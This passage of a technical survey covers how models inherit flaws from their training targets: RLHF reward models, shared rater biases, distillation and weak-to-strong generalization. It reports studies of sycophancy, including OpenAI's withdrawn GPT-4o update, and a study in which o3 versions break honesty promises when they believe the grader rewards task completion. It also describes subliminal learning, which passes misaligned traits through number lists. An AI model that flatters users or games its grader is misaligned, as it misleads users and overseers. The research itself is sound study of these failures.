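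Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. It does this without fitting scores. At β = 4.6, the exact formulas give a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning and at most 5.5 for RLHF without a KL limit.

RLHF does so much worse with a KL limit because the reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. If most of the data compares A and B with a third answer, the fit can put A and B in the wrong order. This error is harmless if the final model can give the third answer, but a tight KL limit may restrict it to A and B. The unbounded case arises when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

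In the three-answer example, too, the winner depends on which comparisons developers collect. B scores highest when raters compare each pair equally often, but A overtakes it once they compare A with B more than four and a half times as often as either of the other two pairs. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley-Terry fit. It collects extra comparisons for new and highly ranked models. All these bounds describe worst cases. It remains an open question how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model.

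### Biases that raters share

Disagreement between raters appears in the data as split choices, but a bias they all share looks like consensus. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which quality checks based on agreement between raters will miss.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when raters' choices lead a reward model to favour it. For every pairing of an answer that endorses the user's false belief with one that corrects it, the share of raters who prefer the endorsement can be converted into log-odds. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the mean of these log-odds is positive.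 Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward model that favours correction on average. For example, if they prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the mean is slightly negative and correction scores higher on average.

They then measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's false suggestion above correction. For each question, they added such a suggestion, generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the models usually, but not reliably, scored the truth higher.

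It is less clear that raters are to blame. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The four reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of all pairs, and in more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness.

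Some of these preferences probably come from correlations in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, raters picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany other qualities that raters like. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated it, people liked it less, but the reward models still favoured it. A reward model can therefore acquire a bias that its raters don't have, because using any feature that helps predict their choices lowers the cross-entropy.

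Raters share some blind spots. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied yes-or-no labels for whether a summary is faithful to its source. One unsupported sentence should make the answer "no", but raters often seem to pass a summary that is mostly right. Five language-model judges all flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the dataset. A manual check confirmed 50% to 89% of the flagged sentences as errors, though it covered only 78 sentences in all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on such labels may inherit this leniency, but they did not train any to test this.

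In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Several changes arrived together, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed, but the episode shows that a test based on users' approval can have the same bias as a reward based on their approval.

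### Who rates which answers

Even honest, careful raters can produce a slanted dataset if someone chooses which answers each of them rates. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to call health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to call political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one yields more "unsafe" labels than the reverse, even though the raters and their workloads are the same.

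They tested this on existing datasets in which people had already judged many items, revealing only the judgements that each assignment called for. In two of the four text experiments, 104 people each judged three of 104 chatbot answers, and each answer received three judgements. An algorithm used people's past judgements to choose who judged which answer, aiming to get as many "unsafe" labels as possible. They then trained a language model on the real labels with cross-entropy. The share of new answers the model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher than with assignments that ignored past judgements in one experiment, and 5, 9 and 6 points higher in the others. The 6-point result is uncertain because its interval includes zero. A comparison with two different reference assignments also gave a fall of 5.5 points in that experiment.

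For hazard ratings of driving videos, assignments chosen to raise the scores increased the trained model's ratings by 3.6 points out of 100, and assignments chosen to lower them reduced the ratings by 3.5. The gap between the two models disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's past judgements among the videos that person had rated. The algorithm therefore relied on which content each person judged harshly, not just on who was harsh overall.

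These experiments used direct ratings instead of pairwise comparisons, but a reward model's target distribution also depends partly on which raters label which examples.

### What optimisation against the scores adds

The next stage of RLHF is reinforcement learning, not cross-entropy training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. There are no target answers, and the trained model need not give each answer as often as raters preferred it.

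When training penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, the optimal model's probability for each answer is the starting probability times e^(k·r), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and k grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the 60:40 split has put A's score 0.405 above B's. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time at k = 1, 88% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 10. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without any penalty, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer and minority preferences disappear.

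A small bias in the scores can therefore become a large one in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues checked this with a simpler form of optimisation, drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Drawing more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. Their formula also predicts little change where the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there is little to reweight.

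Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval, much as the human simulator aims for whatever a person would believe. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewards, then gave the copies tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On coding tasks, too, the influence of beliefs about the grader tended to grow during training, though more on some tasks than others. The graders were automated,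 so the finding concerns reinforcement learning in general, not scores fitted to human choices.

### Proposed repairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of scores to each answer, instead of a single score, to keep disagreement visible. They tested this on data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this adjustment, the new method preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model. Scoring near the bottom of the range also penalises any answer that divides raters, including one that a minority badly needs. Models of individual annotators address disagreement more directly, but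 they require developers to record who made each choice.

Raters could also mark every option they find reasonable instead of having to choose one, which separates real preferences from arbitrary picks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, though their study is about testing automated judges, not training reward models. Neither this change nor Nash learning would remove a bias that all raters share.

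Developers can target a shared bias if they know what it is. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated form of the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, but their disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose such answers even less often.

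Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest change to the trained model that stops optimisation from making it more sycophantic than the starting model, though any sycophancy in the starting model would remain. They have not tested this version, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement. A language model trained to score highly may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

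To counter slanted assignments, Liu and colleagues used a public rule that ignores past judgements to assign half of the pairings between people and videos. The gap between the models steered up and down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, with no loss of ratings. Requiring each person to rate a set mix of content also narrowed the gap for videos, but it had no clear effect on the scores in the text experiments, where the content groups did not match how raters disagreed.

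## What a student inherits when another model writes the targets

Developers can also have another model write the targets, which costs less than paying people and yields as many examples as they want. Training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, is called distillation. Developers usually use it to make a small, fast model that behaves like a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credit Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version that compressed a large group of models into a single small one.

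### Sampled answers and soft labels

A teacher can write an answer, which the student treats like a human label, or it can supply a soft label containing its probability for every possible answer. If the teacher samples its answers at temperature 1, the student's expected loss is the same for both kinds of target. Training on either minimises the forward KL from teacher to student, as *KDRL* (2025) derives for answers sampled from a language model. The best possible student therefore reproduces the teacher's probabilities, including the wrong ones. For example, if the teacher assigns a 70% probability to "dog" for a photograph of a wolf, the student will too.

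Soft labels convey this distribution with far fewer examples. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 10%, one soft label gives that figure exactly, while an estimate from 900 sampled answers would typically be off by a percentage point. Cui and Pei (2026) show in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that averaging k of the teacher's answers reduces the noise in proportion to 1/k. They also found that students trained on one sampled answer per question vary too little in their own answers, even though separately trained students still differ from one another. Such students can easily become too certain, as can those trained on single human labels.

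Soft labels help most with rare answers. Hinton and colleagues describe a classifier of handwritten digits that gives one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another 2, the two probabilities might be reversed. These ratios show which digits each image resembles, but a million sampled answers would include "3" only about once. Such tiny probabilities barely affect the loss even in a soft label, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both models during training. At temperature 20, a 3 becomes about half as probable as a 2, and a 7 just over a third as probable. A student that matches the teacher at this temperature also matches it at temperature 1.

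"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which a small network trained on ordinary labels made 146 errors on the test images. Adding the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20 cut this to 74, close to the teacher's 67. A student trained without any images of 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction for its general tendency to predict "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

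### Small classifiers trained on a language model's labels

A student trained to copy a teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) used two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to label texts for four tasks. It then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier, on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on the datasets' own labels. The table gives accuracy followed by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts every class equally, however rare.

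| Task | Original labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.84 / 93.82 | 93.33 / 93.31 | 92.95 / 92.94 |
| Product categories | 96.26 / 96.23 | 66.05 / 66.62 | 92.74 / 92.88 |
| Stance of political manifestos | 83.56 / 79.38 | 66.02 / 41.91 | 71.51 / 60.62 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.13 / 75.24 | 86.86 / 65.18 | 83.89 / 56.53 |

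The film-review classifier lost almost no accuracy, while accuracy on product categories fell from 96.26% to 66.05% with the smaller labeller. On the manifestos, using that labeller lowered accuracy by 18 points but macro-F1 by 37, because performance fell mostly on the rare classes. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the language model and the classifier trained on its labels did badly on these classes. A larger labeller did not always help, since on the tweets the 7B model's labels produced the worse classifier.

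Lu and Smith explain the losses by splitting the student's expected divergence from the truth into two parts, approximately:

KL(truth ‖ labeller) + average KL(labeller ‖ student)

More labels can shrink the divergence between labeller and student, but not the divergence between labeller and truth. This is consistent with the early plateaus in the experiments, where additional labels from the language model soon stopped improving the classifier. It helped more to prompt the 7B model several times with different worked examples and restore the correct original label wherever its answer changed. Accuracy on the manifestos rose from 71.51% to 81.58%, although labelling each text several times reduces the savings.

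### How closely students match their teachers

In practice, students often fall well short of copying their teachers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a student's top answer matched its teacher's on new images in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). For a small network reading handwritten digits, agreement exceeded 99%. For a larger network sorting photographs into 100 categories, it stayed below 80%, even though the student had the teacher's architecture and could have matched it exactly.

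Stanton and colleagues traced the student's failure to match its teacher mainly to optimisation. In a simplified version of the experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when they started the student's weights three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones. This showed that a matching set of weights existed, but gradient descent did not find it from an ordinary starting point.

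Later studies also found that students copy their teachers imperfectly, but they disagree about how much this matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never fully agreed with their teachers, and on small datasets those that agreed more gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made language models' answers resemble their teachers' more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the resemblance barely predicted how well the students performed. Some students outperform their teachers, which an exact copy could not do.

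A better teacher can also be harder to copy. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teacher and student language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher improved, and beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. The researchers attribute this to a gap in learning capacity between teacher and student, which includes both what the student can represent and how well training can optimise it.

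### On-policy distillation

A student trained on the teacher's text learns to continue what the teacher wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own. One early mistake can take it into passages unlike anything in its training data, where it makes more mistakes.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including at positions that follow the student's own errors. Averaged over several student sizes, students improved 2.1 times as much as with earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

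The loss in this method can still be forward KL, but most recent versions use reverse KL. One reason is convenience. Reverse KL averages over the student's own outputs, so developers can estimate it from the tokens the student has just written, giving each token a reward of

log p(token) − log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The reward is negative when the student uses a token more readily than the teacher would. Tokens that the student never tries receive no reward at all, so this training does little to restore options that the student has neglected. The student can end up like the narrow curve in the building-age example, which matched one group of answers and ignored the other.

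The choice of divergence matters because language-model students rarely have the capacity and exact training needed to match their teachers, as *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes. In practice, reverse KL tends to preserve the teacher's most likely continuations and lose the alternatives. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that, in mathematical answers, the teacher was substantially uncertain about the next token at 18.5% of positions, while the student was at 6.8%. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain preserved more of this variety. It also increased, by about 5 percentage points, the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter student solved at least once in eight attempts.

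On-policy students can acquire habits that their teachers don't have. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared two pairs of models on competition mathematics. In the successful pair, training raised the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But after up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a manual check, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve.

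In the other pair, 99.4% of the trained student's answers ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers reached its limit, and none were severely repetitive. But among the student's early attempts, the teacher scored the long, repetitive ones highest, perhaps because each repetition is easy to predict from the last. The student had learned to produce text that the teacher scores highly, which differed from what the teacher writes. Leaving out answers that hit the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by about 3 points.

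### Traits in unrelated data

A student can even inherit a trait that has nothing to do with its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they and others have since repeated:

1. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
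2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student that starts as the same model, but without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student names cats much more often than before, sometimes with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The 2025 experiments found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, although in Qwen it appeared for only a few animals. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning, and from teachers that had acquired the trait by fine-tuning instead of from a prompt. Traits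 other than animal preferences transferred too, including misaligned behaviour.

No list of numbers mentions a cat, but together the lists differ from those the model would write without the instruction. Suppose the instruction raises the share of even numbers from 50% to 52%. An even number is then 1.04 times as probable with the instruction as without it, and an odd number 0.96 times, so a single number reveals almost nothing. The average evidence per number is

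0.52 log(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 log(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats

Over 10,000 numbers, this adds up to 8 nats, so the whole collection is about 3,000 times more probable with the instruction than without it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, prove in general that a trait leaves a statistical trace in the teacher's answers even when no single answer shows it. For each answer, they take its log-probability under the trait prompt and subtract its average log-probability under neutral prompts. The difference can be positive or negative for a single answer, but its expected value equals the average KL divergence from the trait prompt's distribution to the neutral ones, so it is positive whenever the trait prompt changes the distribution of answers. If the trait concerns cats, for example, a filter that checks each answer for mentions of cats does not remove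 the trace.

The trace can be specific enough to identify the prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and searched for the system prompt that best predicted the teacher's numbers. The loss is again an entropy plus a KL divergence, so in theory the teacher's prompt gives the lowest loss. Their proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled at temperature 1, but the search also worked on ordinary filtered datasets. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. The average loss was 0.516 with the model's default prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the teacher's.

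### One gradient step from a shared starting point

This explains how numbers can contain evidence of a trait, but not why learning to predict them changes a student's answers about animals. Cloud and colleagues (2025) offered a theoretical explanation for a teacher that takes a single training step. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of it in a few lines.

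Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and let g be the gradient of the loss on the teacher's task. The teacher takes a small step of size a, which changes its parameters by −a g. Its outputs on unrelated inputs then change by d = −a J g, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to each parameter. The student now takes a step of size b to reduce half the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's on the unrelated inputs. This changes its parameters by b Jᵀd. For small steps, the resulting change in the student's loss on the teacher's task is

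g · (b Jᵀd) = −(b/a) |d|²

This is never positive, so to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned. The student's progress depends on |d|², the squared size of the change in the teacher's outputs on those inputs, so the student learns nothing if the teacher's training left those outputs unchanged.

The argument applies only if the teacher and student start from the same parameters. If they don't, the gap between their outputs no longer comes only from the teacher's training, and the result can have either sign. The argument also covers only one small step, while real training takes many steps on many examples. Li and colleagues argue that part of the helpful effect remains in longer training, though the exact guarantee no longer holds.

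One test of the theory used a digit classifier with extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student became much better than chance at recognising digits, provided it started from the teacher's initial parameters. Stanton and colleagues had found that sharing initial parameters made no difference to agreement between student and teacher, which was about 77% either way. The two findings are compatible because Stanton's students trained directly on the teacher's class probabilities, whereas the students in the digit test received no targets for the task they had to improve at.

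Language models show a similar, though not absolute, dependence. Traits pass most reliably between models with the same base, and Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between models with different bases. Hu and colleagues cite recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects. Such answers may contain patterns with a similar meaning in both models.

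### The competing explanations of 2026

Researchers disagree about how the trace in the numbers gives the student a preference for cats. One proposal, token entanglement, is that making certain numbers more probable also makes an animal's name more probable, because the model's output layer represents them in overlapping ways. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this for students trained on random tokens. Altering the output layer to remove the overlap reduced the paper's measure of transfer from 0.51 to almost zero, while a placebo alteration had no effect. Transfer was nearly as strong when the student saw only the teacher's top token (0.51) as when it saw soft labels (0.55), so withholding the teacher's probabilities offers little protection.

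Entanglement cannot be the whole explanation. Blank and colleagues cite experiments by Schrodi and colleagues in which students still picked up the teacher's traits when the training data excluded entangled tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a small number of "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

Blank and colleagues find that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, almost no preference passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. Among 16 animals, those whose vectors could directly change the model's stated preference were generally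 the ones for which the preference passed to the student through the numbers the teacher wrote. This account also explains why it matters that the teacher and student share a base model, since the same vector would have different side effects on the numbers that another model writes.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used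 plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026), however, found transfer without either LoRA or such an optimiser. Its teachers got their bias from a steering vector instead of a prompt, which transferred traits far more reliably. The digit classifiers do not use LoRA either. Subliminal learning in general is therefore not a LoRA artifact, though the standard experiment with a prompted language model may be. Favourable training conditions may be necessary only when the trace is weak.

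Measurements during training support the idea that a weak signal accumulates. Liu and colleagues compared the trace in each example with the change it caused in the student. After one step the correlation was 0.05 to 0.27, but when they grouped examples by the strength of the trace and trained on each group for 200 steps, it was 0.77 to 0.85. They also added a penalty that limits how far the student moves toward a trait, which developers must identify in advance. In one experiment, the penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

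Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on them shows no sign of it. Hu and colleagues recovered prompts naming the teacher's preferred animal from datasets that had produced no subliminal learning. When they added extra tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the layer that converts tokens into numbers, the preference appeared in some models that had previously seemed immune.

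## The view that a model can do better than its labels

Researchers have used cross-entropy on flawed targets to train chess models that play better than anyone whose games they learned from, and large language models that are more accurate than the small models that labelled their data. Supporters of this view say a model can do better than its labels because different people's mistakes can cancel out, or because a pretrained model may already be able to do the task well enough to need only a rough indication of what its trainers want.

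### Averaging out the mistakes

For a clear photograph of a wolf, a model trained on the hurried annotators' labels gives "wolf" a probability of 0.6 and each other animal 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1:

0.6² : 0.2² : 0.2² = 0.36 : 0.04 : 0.04, which rescales to 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09

The model is now right 82% of the time, and at a temperature of 0.25 it is right 98% of the time.

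Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform the best of the experts who produced its data. In their theory, k experts answer the same questions equally often, and the model has unlimited data. Cross-entropy then leads to the average of the experts' distributions:

q(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y. At temperature 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Any gain must therefore come from a lower temperature, which acts as a majority vote. If always taking the top answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any temperature close enough to zero.

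A model trained on only one expert's labels can still outperform that expert if the expert's errors are random, as the hurried annotators' are. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who guesses at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best answer. As long as ρ is below 1, the best answer is still the most common, so a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the expert.

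Several experts can also make up for one another's ignorance. Suppose five people answer questions with ten possible answers each. Each person knows a different fifth of the subject and guesses at random on the rest, so each is right 28% of the time. On any question, one person knows the answer and the other four guess, so the average of their answers puts 28% probability on the right answer and 8% on each wrong one. Sampling from that average at temperature 1 is still right only 28% of the time, but the most probable answer is always right.

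### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues collected games from Lichess, an online chess site, by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. For each limit, they trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They gave the models no board positions, rules or player ratings. They rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

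The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures. The gain was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-limit model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder. If players blunder in different ways, the most common move at that moment is often sound.

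The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform, since players in the datasets with higher rating limits varied less in the moves they chose from the same position. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Most 1500-rated players would then share some weaknesses, which a vote among them cannot remove. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three datasets and from positions common enough to compare, which leaves out most of the middle game.

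### Specialists who write about what they know

Majority voting requires uncorrelated errors, meaning that one expert's mistake does not make another expert more likely to make the same one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state this condition and describe two other ways a model can do better than its labels, neither of which depends on voting. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about invented people and places, so that the models could not have learned the answers during pretraining.

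In the voting experiment, each expert had the correct version of only 20% of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

When most people share a misconception, a model can still learn the truth if those who know better write about the subject more often. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer's rates are reversed. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that learns the mixture is right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), even at temperature 1. The theorem about temperature does not apply here because it assumes that every expert answers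 every question equally often. In the experiments, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts who kept mostly to their own subjects, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

The remaining way a model can do better than its labels is to combine facts that no single expert knows together. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that place. On questions that required this, a model with a billion parameters was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers are common. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the connecting fact first. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out this fact turns the problem back into the easier one of finding an expert who knows each part.

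### Labels that point to existing knowledge

Averaging does not help a student whose only teacher makes the same mistake every time. If a small teacher model mistakes sarcasm for praise, its most likely label for a sarcastic film review is wrong at every temperature. But a larger student may have learned to recognise sarcasm during pretraining. The labels then only need to show that the task is to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, and the student can apply what it already knows.

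Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could train models more capable than themselves, and they used small models as stand-ins for the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of the true labels, then use it to label the other half of the data.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on these weak labels.
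3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it can do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the performance of the copy trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A perfect copy of the teacher recovers none of it. Weak-to-strong generalization is their name for a student outperforming its weaker teacher.

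The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. With ordinary cross-entropy training, students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Weak labels | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions | The teacher's probabilities | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
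| Chess puzzles | The teacher's most likely move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | The teacher's probability that a rater prefers one answer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, and some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training a chain of models, each on labels from the next smaller one, worked better than training the largest directly on the smallest one's labels. The chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Extra training at predicting the text of the conversations, without preference labels, did help reward models, raising recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues leave open why recovery was so much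 lower in reward modelling than on the language tasks.

They also looked for signs that weak labels draw out existing knowledge. On a subset of the language tasks, they used true labels to fit a linear classifier to the large model's internal activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for ordinary fine-tuning on true labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, which fits the idea that the labels draw out something the model already represents. However, the model's own answers were clearly less accurate than the classifier's 78%.

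### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks by changing the target. They added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy to the weak label + α × cross-entropy to the student's own answer

For a yes-or-no question, this equals ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target:

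target for "yes" = (1 − α)w + αs

Here w is the teacher's probability for "yes", and s is 1 if the student leans towards "yes" and 0 if it leans towards "no". Suppose the teacher gives "yes" 10% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 10%. With α = 0.75 the target is 0.025 + 0.75, or 77.5%, so the student's probability hardly changes.

Two details keep the student from just reinforcing its initial predictions. The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels have more influence early on. The cut-off for s adjusts so that half of the answers in each batch count as "yes", which stops the student from giving the same answer to everything.

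With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Students trained with the term copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

The method made smaller students slightly worse, and it was little help, or harmful, when teacher and student were close in size. It also did poorly on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. The cut-off requires knowing how common each answer should be, which is practical only when there are few possible answers. The term works the same way whether the student or the teacher is right, so it preserves the student's confident mistakes along with its knowledge.

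### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the language experiment with openly available models. The teacher was Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly on them. The student outperformed its teacher on all of the other 21.

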